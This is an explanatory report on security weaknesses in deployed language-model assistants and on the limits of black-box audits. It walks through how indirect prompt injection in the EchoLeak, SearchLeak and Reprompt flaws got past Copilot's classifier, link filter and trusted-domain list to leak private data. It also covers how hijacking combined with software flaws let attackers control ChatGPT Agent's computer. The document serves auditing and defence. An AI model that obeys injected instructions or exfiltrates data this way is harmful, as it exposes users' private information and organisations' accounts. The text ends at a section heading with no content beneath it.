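# Attack surfaces in deployed language model systems that black-box testing misses

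## The parts of a deployed system and what an outside tester can see

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, but few people use one on its own. In products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, other software sits between the user and the model. This software adds instructions, looks things up, blocks some requests, carries out actions and keeps records. A *deployed system* is the model together with all the software and settings through which users reach it, and *scaffolding* is everything in that system except the model. An *attack surface* is the set of points at which someone can influence a system or take data from it. In a modern assistant, much of the attack surface is in the scaffolding.

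Outside researchers, who test a system but do not work for its developer, rely mostly on *black-box testing*. They send inputs and read outputs without seeing what happens in between. Anyone with an account can do this, and it measures what users actually get. The easiest way to see what it misses is to follow one request through an assistant.

### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an employee asks a workplace assistant to find the latest message about a supplier's contract, summarise it, and put the renewal date in the calendar. The sequence below is typical, though some products arrange the parts in a different order or lack a few of them.

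The operator, the company running the assistant, places instructions called the *system prompt* before the employee's sentence in the text the model reads. These instructions set the tone, rule out topics and describe the available tools. The employee normally doesn't see them, only the replies they shape.

Software then adds *memory*, information the assistant stored in one conversation and reads in later ones, such as the employee's request for short summaries. Some products let users view a list of stored memories, but a reply rarely shows which memories were used to produce it.

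The assistant next needs the message itself, which it gets through *retrieval*, which means fetching documents or messages and placing them in the text the model reads. A search component ranks the contents of the mailbox and passes a few extracts to the model. The answer may link to the message, but it will not show what the search component left out or everything it gave the model.

An *input filter* checks the request and, in some products, the retrieved text too. It belongs to the *moderation layer*, the classifiers and rules outside the model that block, reroute or flag inputs and outputs. A classifier is a program, often a small model, that sorts text into categories. When the filter lets a request through, the employee sees no sign of it. If it blocks the request, the employee gets an error or a stock refusal, which can look just like a refusal the model wrote. If it reroutes the request,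 a different model may answer, with or without a notice.

The *model* runs only at this point. It receives one long text containing the system prompt, the memories, the retrieved extracts and the employee's sentence, and it generates a reply piece by piece. The employee watches the words appear and may see a product name such as "Thinking" or "Fast" in a menu, but that name does not identify which version of the model is running. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path of a request into nine layers and lists the exact model version and the machinery that schedules and caches requests among the things an outsider cannot observe.

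The model fills in the calendar by issuing a *tool call*, a request that other software do something. The scaffolding either runs or blocks the call, sometimes after prompting the employee to confirm, and returns the result to the model, which may then make more calls. The employee sees a status line and, if the task succeeds, a correct calendar entry, but usually not the exact contents of each call or any failed attempts.

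An *output filter* then checks the draft reply. If it removes or replaces anything, the employee sees only the changed reply and cannot recover the draft.

The last part is the *log*, the operator's record of what happened. The employee has only a chat history, which contains much less. A good log holds the retrieved extracts, the filter's decisions and every tool call, but not all logs are this complete. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, note that the full text assembled for the model exists only briefly and that operators rarely keep it.

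One company seldom runs all of these parts. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical workplace mental health chatbot. A user writes of feeling overwhelmed. A company database supplies the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier bought from another firm labels the case a crisis, and a third party's model writes a therapeutic reply. The user's moment of stress ends up as a formal report, which can happen without any part malfunctioning. Even the suppliers typically see only the parts they manage.

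### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

The model in the calendar example reads a single text that combines the words of the operator, the employee, and whoever wrote the retrieved message. If a retrieved web page or email contains text worded as an instruction, the model may follow it as though the user had given it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this *indirect prompt injection* in *Not what you've signed up for*, and listed data theft, fraud and doctored summaries among its possible effects. Earlier researchers studying attacks on language models had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

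Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models offer no such separation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the centre warned that developers may never fully eliminate this class of flaw and that defenders should work on limiting the damage.

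Limiting the damage depends largely on the scaffolding, which determines what private data the model can read and where it can send data. The danger is *exfiltration*, which means sending private data out of a system without permission. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes it as using a poisoned email to extract sensitive data without direct interaction with the user.

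A tester who only types into the chat box will miss all of this, because they are acting as the user and the attack comes from someone else. To examine the risk, a tester has to control a source the system retrieves from and be able to detect harm that never appears in the reply.

### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case against relying on black-box tests. It defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs for a system, submit them and analyse the outputs. *White-box access* lets a tester inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training), activations (the intermediate values it computes while running) and gradients (which show how small changes would alter its output), and train the model further. *Outside-the-box access* is information about how the system was built and is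 run, such as source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. The paper also describes many degrees of grey-box access between black-box and white-box, which later proposals such as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) arrange into graded levels.

A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers choose the ones they guess are relevant and miss rare failures and deliberately planted ones. They can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but no finite set of queries can prove that there are no faults. A developer who knows the test can also correct the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying cause, so a clean result doesn't show that the system is sound.

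Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between black-box and white-box access with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to pander to its user. An auditor might fear that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Black-box testing can only collect examples. With white-box access, the auditor could use classifiers to check whether the model's activations contain any information about the user's politics. If no classifier could find any, that would be much stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

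Engineers normally find faults by examining components one at a time, which black-box access prevents. For example, Casper and colleagues note that an outsider cannot study input and output filters apart from the rest of the system. White-box access to the model would not solve this, because filters, retrieval indexes and logs sit outside the weights. Neumann and Singh make the same point about models with public weights, whose scaffolding can remain closed. Testers of scaffolding mostly need outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues expect the information this provides to help auditors design better tests, notice likely problems and trace faults to their source, though they call extra access necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

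In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access helps an auditor. They trained small networks to act as auditors and varied how far into a model the auditor could look, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was. They found that the value of access depended on the task.

- When the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, more data and computing power helped more than deeper access.
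- When it had to detect a developer who had swapped in false answers, access was decisive.
- When it had to spot lies by four large language models, a first hidden layer of activations was crucial. On kinds of lie absent from the auditor's training, more access did not always help.

These results weaken the claim that more access always makes an audit better. They are less relevant to scaffolding, because Goyal and colleagues varied access only to the model itself, from its output inward through its layers, and two of their three tasks used small classifiers they had trained themselves. They say that others could extend the method to documentation and logs. Until someone does, the case for outside-the-box access rests on arguments and incidents, not comparable measurements.

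Researchers also use the term "grey-box access" differently. Casper and colleagues use it to mean a partial view of the model's internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for an investigator who has logs, system prompts, retrieval stores and records of tool calls but no access to the weights. An audit report that mentions "grey-box access" therefore needs to list what the auditors had.

### Out of reach, invisible, untraceable

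Three different obstacles can stand between a tester and a part of the system.

An outside tester may be unable to reach some parts of a deployed system. Their prompts can't test how an operator keeps logs, or a feature that the operator offers only to certain customers. Terms of service also often restrict automated use of chat interfaces, which keeps outsiders from testing them at scale.

Testers can also reach some parts of a system without seeing them. Every message they send passes through the input filter and sits beside the system prompt, but they can inspect neither. Changes to the system are just as hard to see. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the same OpenAI model endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

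Finally, a tester may see an effect without being able to see its cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, a prompt injection, a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and retrieval store but cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can examine the training data. A regulator that has only the harmful outputs must infer the cause from them, so its conclusion is the least certain of the three.

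Ordinary safety scores have the same problem. In a second invented example, testers send 100 harmful requests to each of two systems. Each system has a model that can decline requests and a filter that can stop requests the model doesn't decline.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the model declines | 90 | 10 |
| Requests left for the filter | 10 | 90 |
| Requests the filter stops | 9 | 89 |
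| Harmful answers the tester receives | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answers with the filter off | 10 | 90 |

The share of harmful requests that succeed is the share the model answers multiplied by the share of those the filter misses. For A that is 10% times 10%, and for B it is 90% times about 1.1%, so both come to 1%. If a refusal by the model and a block by the filter look the same to the tester, a tester who sent a million requests could measure the 1% very precisely but couldn't determine either factor.

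The 1% figure may be enough for someone who only wants to know how the product behaves today. But if the filter fails, an attacker gets around it, or the developer sells the same model to businesses without it, system B produces nine times as many harmful answers as system A. The two systems also need different repairs, since A has the weaker filter and B has the weaker model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns of the same masking in capability tests, where safeguards on a deployed system can hide the upper limit of what the model can do.

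### Testing the model is not testing the product

Many researchers use an application programming interface (API) instead of the chat window. Their own software sends prompts to a model and collects the replies, which is fast and repeatable. This also bypasses much of the scaffolding, because an API request normally leaves out the chat product's hidden system prompt and memories, and includes tools only if the researcher asks for them.

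Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the API and the chat interface, within seconds of each other, using nine sets of test questions. They opened a fresh browser session each time, turned memory off and disabled tools where they could. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and higher for all seven systems. Some gaps were far larger. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the chat interface. A few results were better in the chat interface.

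Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the interface. Adding system prompts that had circulated publicly made the API's answers about as inconsistent from run to run as the interface's, but it barely changed the accuracy gap, which went from an average of 6.5 points to 6.4 across the five systems with such prompts. Changing the settings that control randomness had no significant effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell which layer is responsible. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the API and the interface use the same version of the model, so part of the gap may not come from scaffolding.

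The gap between a model's behaviour through the API and in the chat interface varies by model. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a second model played a user sliding into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. The study is small, and its two human graders agreed only moderately, but the reversal would be hard to correct for with any simple adjustment. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a later comparison of flattery and over-agreement, found more of this behaviour in the consumer interface for three of four models. For DeepSeek, one measure was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in the interface.

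Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' health questions to two OpenAI models through the API and ChatGPT. Reassuringly, the medical content of the answers varied only modestly between the two routes, but the manner of the answers varied more. GPT-5.3 asked for further information in 54% of runs through the API, 76% in ChatGPT and 91% in ChatGPT Health, a version of the product for medical questions. GPT-5.4 did the reverse, asking in 77% of runs through the API and 52% in ChatGPT. Pu and colleagues had switched off memory and connected no medical records. They expect those features to widen the gap in ordinary use, and note that outsiders currently have no scalable way to test them.

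An API result is still good evidence about a model in a stated configuration, but a tester has to test the product separately to know whether the result holds there.

### The criticism of AI red teaming

*Red teaming* is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws before an enemy does. Armies developed it, and computer security specialists later took it up. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that much was lost when AI developers adopted it. They say AI red teams concentrate on getting bad outputs from an individual model and neglect the software, users and organisations around it. They also say these teams start too late, because a team that receives a finished product can no longer question its design.

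Their remedy is to red-team at two levels. Model-level red teaming looks for the model's limits and unexpected behaviour. System-level red teaming covers the whole life of the product, from the decision to build it through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to its retirement. It focuses especially on the connections between components, where an attacker might alter an input or intercept an output. Findings at each level should inform work at the other, so that testers who find a flaw in the model also re-examine the tools connected to it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) also argues that red teams must test AI systems as systems, and adds that much AI red teaming fails to imitate what real attackers do.

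Majumdar and colleagues base their case on published work and the experience of the cybersecurity field, but they don't measure how AI red teams divide their time. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not work as well on software whose output varies between runs. The walk-through above still supports their main complaint, because most of its steps lie outside the model.

Outside testers would struggle to follow the advice to test the connections between components, because they would need to know what the components are. A developer's internal red team can ask a colleague. But internal teams can miss things too. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), they have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often encounter behaviour in real use that never arises in controlled tests.

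## Retrieval and the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's own material. It searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Itay Ravia heads the research group, then called Aim Labs, that found that a stranger could steal some of this material by sending a single email.

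### How a stranger's email gets in front of the model

Microsoft has not published the design of Copilot's retrieval engine, but many such engines work in roughly the same way. The software cuts each document into passages. A small model called an embedder turns each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The embedder does the same to the user's question. The software then compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p* by taking the cosine of the angle between them:

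cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

A score near 1 means that the two are close in subject. The passages with the highest scores go to the model.

Suppose an employee asks how much parental leave the company offers. The staff handbook scores 0.88, a manager's private email about a colleague's leave scores 0.83, an email about leave from an unknown sender scores 0.81, and the draft accounts score 0.35. The score doesn't depend on who wrote a passage, so if the engine takes the top three, the model reads the stranger's email along with the handbook and the manager's private email.

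Permission checks don't help here because they establish whether the employee may read a document, and employees may read everything in their own mailboxes, including messages from strangers. Before EchoLeak, Bargury (2024) had pointed out in *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that Copilot read messages from outside an organisation and did not distinguish them from internal ones.

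### The four boundaries that failed

Aim Labs built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), gives the later dates. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and finished them in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the standard public catalogue of software flaws.

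Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft's score is higher because it includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a limited ability to alter data. Aim Labs' question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers.

The attack began with an email to an employee. It took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and the retrieval engine selected that email. Aim Labs wrote the email to cover many routine workplace topics, which made a match more likely. After retrieval, the stolen data had to get past four boundaries.

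Microsoft's *injection classifier* was supposed to catch hidden instructions, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past the classifier by wording the email as ordinary business instructions to its human recipient. Such an email is hard to flag because colleagues and clients routinely send instructions.

The model then followed the instructions and put private data into a web address in its answer. Visiting the address would send that data to the server. A *link filter* removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing a link and missed a less common one. At this stage the employee still had to click the link for the data to leak.

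*Automatic loading of images* removed the need for a click. The link filter had the same gap for images as for links, so an answer containing an image would make the employee's browser contact the image's address. Ravia counts three vulnerabilities in the chain rather than four, probably because loading images automatically is normal browser behaviour.

The last boundary was a list of trusted domains. Copilot's web page allowed the browser to load images only from these domains, most of them Microsoft's. Aim Labs looked for a listed site that would forward a request elsewhere. It first found a SharePoint service that required the victim to accept an invitation, then a Teams service that did not. The browser was allowed to contact the Teams service, and Microsoft's server then sent a request to the attacker.

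The attacker could also stop Copilot from citing the email as a source. Reddy and Gujral suggest that the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image. The attacker could steal anything in the text assembled for the model, such as the chat history and any documents Copilot had just retrieved. That text would not include everything the employee could open.

### Why a test of the model would miss it

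Someone testing the underlying model through an API would have met none of these safeguards. They could have shown that the model follows instructions hidden in an email, and might have seen it write private data into a web address. But the address leaks data only when a browser loads it, and whether that happens depends on software the API tester isn't using.

Testing each safeguard separately would have caught part of the problem. Running the link filter against every accepted way of writing a link would have exposed its gap. The trusted-domain list would probably have passed its own test, since browsers did block images from unlisted sites. The Teams service would have passed too, because Microsoft had built it to fetch previews of outside pages. It became dangerous only when it was included on a list that Copilot relied on to stop data from leaving.

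The model still mattered, since one that never followed instructions in retrieved text would have stopped EchoLeak at the start. But all current models are vulnerable to prompt injection to some degree, so testers learn little about how much harm a particular product allows by finding that its model is vulnerable.

### What Aim Labs could see and what it had to guess

Aim Labs found EchoLeak without privileged access, which is good evidence that outsiders can test scaffolding. But the researchers had to do more than type prompts and read replies. In effect, they wrote to the employee as the attacker, questioned Copilot as the employee, and checked what arrived at their own server.

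Much of the information the researchers needed was visible to any Copilot user. The browser enforces a web page's list of trusted domains, so the page has to send it the list, and anyone with Copilot open could read it. Copilot's answers showed which links got past the filter. The researchers could also try the listed Microsoft services until they found one that forwarded requests, which Ravia describes as tedious.

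The researchers had to guess how Copilot's retrieval engine worked. Ravia reasons as though Copilot uses vectors but says that it "might or might not". The group used a fairly crude method to make an email match many questions, and it worked. They had also developed a more precise method and tested the idea on a public OpenAI embedder, but they couldn't use it on Copilot without knowing which embedder Copilot used.

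The classifier was just as hard to study. Ravia attributes its failure to a shortage of realistic training examples, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot see the training data. When an email gets through, they can tell that the classifier did not stop it, but not how close it came to doing so.

Microsoft's staff could have checked all of this directly. They could look up the classifier's score for the email, the ranking that put the email into the answer, and the exact text the model received. They could also read the link filter's code and ask colleagues which trusted sites fetched pages from elsewhere. The flaw still reached a released product, so access is not enough unless somebody also thinks of what to check.

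Microsoft said that no customers were affected by EchoLeak, but only Microsoft could determine whether criminals had exploited the flaw before researchers found it. Customers' own records were an uncertain check because Copilot's audit log also had a flaw.

On this evidence, inside access would have made the search faster and more thorough, but it wasn't necessary for finding one serious flaw. It matters more for working out how many similar routes remained, which one successful attack doesn't show.

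### Reprompt and SearchLeak

Researchers at Varonis, another security company, published further Copilot flaws in 2026. *Reprompt* concerned Copilot Personal, the consumer product, and did not affect businesses using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link that contained a prompt, and Copilot ran the prompt as if the victim had typed it. Copilot had a safeguard against sending private data to outside sites, but it covered only the first web request. The attacker's server could then send Copilot new instructions based on what it had already learned, even after the victim closed the chat. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

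Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the second flaw, which was in the business product, Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The attack also started with one click on a Microsoft link carrying a prompt, this time in Copilot's search page. Copilot searched the victim's mail, calendar and files and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. Copilot's answers appear piece by piece, so the browser loaded the image before the safeguard ran. The request went to Bing, a trusted site, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address. Varonis says the attack needed all three weaknesses. The data at risk included emailed security codes, which could let an attacker take over other accounts.

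Microsoft's official notice, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), labels SearchLeak critical but scores it 6.5. It lists no exploitation and says that Microsoft has fully fixed the flaw. The gap between this score and EchoLeak's 9.3 overstates the difference between the two flaws. The US database scores EchoLeak 7.5, and its ratings for EchoLeak match Microsoft's for SearchLeak except that SearchLeak requires a click.

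SearchLeak got data out in almost the same way as EchoLeak. In both attacks, an image loaded automatically and a trusted Microsoft service carried the data out. Teams and Bing were both on the list of trusted domains that Ravia published in June 2025, a year before Varonis described SearchLeak. Microsoft had closed the Teams route, but Bing offered a similar one. Retrieval supplied the data that SearchLeak stole, but the instructions arrived through a link rather than a retrieved email, as they had in EchoLeak.

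Reprompt resembles the other two less closely. Varonis calls it "fundamentally different" from EchoLeak because the victim need not ask Copilot anything or connect any other service, which is a fair description of how the attack gets in. It also used neither an image nor a trusted domain to get data out. But in all three, a safeguard worked in the obvious case and not in the next one. Varonis guesses that Microsoft limited the safeguard against Reprompt to the first request for speed, but outsiders can't be sure, or even tell whether the safeguard was a filter or something the model had learned to do.

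In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post that takes its title from Ravia's, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes a broader pattern that fits all three. Data theft becomes possible whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Willison had already seen such attacks in about a dozen products.

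These later cases are in one respect easier for outsiders to test, because the attack text enters through the prompt box, where any user can experiment. In SearchLeak, however, the leak happened while the answer was still appearing, so a tester who read only the finished answer would have seen the safeguard working. Catching the leak required watching the browser's network traffic.

Outsiders can sometimes learn about a product's internals from the product itself. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another flaw in Copilot Personal, which Varonis reported in December 2025 and Microsoft patched in August 2026. Its researchers asked Copilot whether a link could run a prompt without the user's consent. Copilot answered no, and its explanation mentioned an undocumented setting that Microsoft had supposedly disabled. The setting worked when the researchers tried it, so a tester would be unwise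 to trust a model's account of its own scaffolding without checking it.

### Proposed defences and their limits

Ravia and Willison disagree about whether EchoLeak needs a new name. Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia argues that specific names lead to specific defences, as happened when programmers separated stack overflows from other memory errors. Willison considers it ordinary prompt injection. Aim Labs sells a product that it says blocks scope violations, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the new term. Such a defence might still work, because the scaffolding can record where each passage came from even if the model can't use that information reliably.

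Reddy and Gujral propose a longer set of defences and estimate which of them would have stopped data from leaving without a click.

| Defence | Stops the automatic leak? |
|---|---|
| Label outside text and tell the model not to obey it | No |
| Answer from internal sources unless the user asks otherwise | No |
| Allow only a few safe formats in answers | No |
| Allow links only to approved addresses | Yes |
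| Keep a strict list of sites that images can come from | Yes |
| Load images through a proxy that accepts only signed addresses | Yes |
| Require a person's approval when outside content is involved | Yes |
| Monitor outgoing data for private information | No |

These are informed guesses. Reddy and Gujral refer at one point to "our tests", but they also state that they used only public information and ran no experiments. Their second "No" contradicts their own statement that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. That statement seems right, since instructions in an email can't affect a model that never receives it.

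Labels are weaker because they depend on the model following them, which is what the attacker is trying to subvert. EchoLeak showed that an attacker can get past a filter on incoming text by rephrasing, and a more aggressive filter has the same weakness. Reddy and Gujral therefore recommend several layers of defense, so that one failure isn't enough for an attack to succeed. However, Copilot already had several layers, and Aim Labs bypassed them one after another.

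Controls on where data can go look more promising because they don't depend on recognising malicious text, but Microsoft's list of trusted domains didn't prevent EchoLeak or SearchLeak. A strict list has to exclude every service that will fetch a URL supplied by an outsider, which is difficult because Microsoft runs so many services. Varonis advises companies to check their lists for such services and to sanitise answers as the browser displays them, rather than afterwards.

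Restricting retrieval addresses the problem earlier but makes the assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral suggest sorting sources into levels of trust and drawing each answer from only one level. An employee could then ask Copilot to summarize a supplier's email, but Copilot couldn't compare the email with the company's own copy of the contract, which is the kind of task people buy Copilot for.

It's unclear whether customers could have chosen this trade-off in time. Ravia wrote that, as far as the group knew, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak, but according to Aim Labs' FAQ, organisations can set Copilot to ignore outside email. Both could be true if the setting arrived with Microsoft's patches, and Reddy and Gujral mention reports that the patches added such options.

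## Tool calls and the US government's test of ChatGPT Agent

The Copilot attacks stole data from an assistant that mainly looked things up and answered questions. An assistant that also operates websites and runs code gives an attacker more to misuse, and every tool it calls is software that can have its own faults. In 2025, US government testers found two such faults in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. They first thought that no attacker could use the faults, but changed their minds after combining them with an attack on the agent's behaviour.

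### What each tool adds

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent to paying subscribers on July 17, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests tasks such as buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast and briefing the user on upcoming client meetings. The agent worked on its own virtual computer, which OpenAI hosted. It had a visual browser for clicking through pages, a simpler text browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors that read from accounts such as Gmail and GitHub. The tools shared one machine, so the agent could download a file in the browser, change it in the terminal and open the result in the browser.

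Browser makers regularly repair security flaws because browsers have to process pages published by strangers. This browser also held the user's logins. When a site required a password, the user took over the browser and signed in, and the site stored a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies a signed-in user on later visits. Cookies could remain after the task ended. Anyone who gains control of such a browser can act as the user without learning the password.

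A terminal is safe only if the software isolating it keeps code away from files and networks it shouldn't reach. Mistakes in this isolation are a familiar kind of security flaw, unrelated to language models. Connectors depend on stored permissions, which software can check wrongly. OpenAI's connectors were read-only, so the agent had to sign in through the browser to change anything in an account.

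OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several precautions. The terminal could download only images and certain datasets, and OpenAI had switched off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers couldn't use injected instructions to steal data from it. Filters checked for injections. The agent was supposed to ask before taking consequential actions, and on sensitive sites such as email and banking, it paused if the user stopped watching.

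### What the government testers found

The testers came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes their work. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the CAISI team understand the system's architecture, and the team later attacked the released product.

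The team found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have got past OpenAI's protections and remotely controlled the computers the agent could access during the session. The attacker could also have impersonated the user on other websites the user had logged in to.

CAISI first judged the flaws unexploitable because of security measures in the product's design. On further analysis, it found a way around those measures by adding *agent hijacking*. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* defines this as a type of indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take unintended, harmful actions. The combined attack defeated several AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

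CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the first, mistaken judgement of the flaws to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's post attributes it to CAISI. If the post is right, specialists who knew both conventional security and AI agents at first underrated flaws they had found themselves.

The CAISI team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. Any subscriber could use the same tool, though few would have had the team's skills or its early look at the architecture.

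### Why separate tests would have misjudged the risk

Conventional security testers check whether an attacker can reach a flaw. A building inspector might reasonably give low priority to a broken lock on a back door that opens only from the inside. The repair becomes urgent if the building has a caretaker who will open the door for anyone with a plausible story. OpenAI hasn't said whether the flaws CAISI found had this form, but hijacking an agent has a similar effect because it gives an outsider influence over something already inside the defences. A tester who treats the agent as fixed, obedient software will miss this risk.

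Tests of the model, by contrast, can miss flaws in the software around it. CAISI's earlier experiments, first published in January 2025, used AgentDojo, a public test kit that gives an agent simulated tools for tasks such as banking and travel. Each test asks the agent to do something legitimate and places a malicious instruction in the material it reads. These tests measure how often the agent follows the malicious instruction. They can't reveal a flaw in a real product's browser because they don't include that browser. The prompt-injection scores in OpenAI's system card have the same limit. The card states that they cover the model's behaviour, "not our full end-to-end stack" of defences.

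In a model test of ChatGPT Agent, testers might therefore have found that attackers could sometimes hijack it, and judged the harm by what its tools were meant to do, such as sending an email or filling in a form. They would not have counted control of the computer, which only the software flaws made possible.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes such attacks using a framework borrowed from conventional security. An attacker needs a *source*, a way to influence the system, and a *sink*, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Model tests mostly examine sources, while conventional security tests mostly examine sinks. CAISI's finding depended on the connection between a source and a sink, so two separate teams could each have done competent work and reported a modest risk.

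CAISI was well placed to look for this connection because, in its earlier AgentDojo experiments, it had given an agent a command line on a simulated user's computer and frequently got the agent to download and run an untrusted program. CAISI noted that this could let an attacker start a conventional cyberattack. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted hijacking in AgentDojo's tests. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. After CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks for that model, the strongest new attack worked 81% of the time, so a good score against old attacks was weak evidence of safety.

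A 50% success rate might sound like a coin toss that a user could hope to win, but an attacker can often try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.5ⁿ

or 75% after two attempts and 97% after five. Real attempts are less independent than that. When CAISI repeated five AgentDojo attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Had each attack had the same 57% chance on every attempt, nearly all would have succeeded at least once, so some of them must have kept failing. OpenAI's post doesn't say whether repeated attempts on ChatGPT Agent would have helped. Even without them, an attacker who reached many users would have needed only some of the attempts to work.

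### Gaps in the public account

Nearly everything known about the test comes from a single post by OpenAI, whose product CAISI attacked. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short notice that describes no findings and refers readers to the companies' posts.

OpenAI's post gives no severity score or catalogue number for the flaws, though Microsoft published both for EchoLeak. OpenAI also doesn't say there how many trials the 50% figure is based on, what the user had to do for the attack to work, or what it changed afterwards. It is unclear from the post whether a success meant controlling the computer, impersonating the user or both. The quick repair probably dealt with the software flaws, since these usually have definite fixes. Hijacking doesn't, as OpenAI acknowledged in a post quoted by Fortune (2025).

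The system card omits details of other injection tests to avoid helping attackers. That reason also justifies not naming the flaws CAISI found or explaining how they work, but it doesn't justify leaving out the number of trials.

More importantly, the post doesn't say whether anyone else exploited the flaws before OpenAI fixed them. Customers were already using the product by then, and the post mentions no search for earlier attacks. Business customers would have struggled to search for themselves. Their compliance logs included conversations with the agent but not its individual actions, such as its use of the virtual computer, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*.

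The post says early access helped CAISI understand the architecture, but it doesn't specify whether CAISI received documents, source code or just the product ahead of its release. It is therefore hard to tell how much the early access contributed compared with having the right mix of specialists. OpenAI gives a much more detailed list of what it provided to British testers of its biology filters.

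CAISI's result doesn't automatically apply to OpenAI's current products either. The company has replaced ChatGPT Agent with ChatGPT Work, which it began rolling out in July 2026, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* (2026) reported. ChatGPT Work still has the combination of powers that made the 2025 flaws serious. Since August 2026, it has been able to carry out tasks on some websites that require a login, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, a session may stay signed in for future tasks.

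### ShadowLeak and data that left from OpenAI's servers

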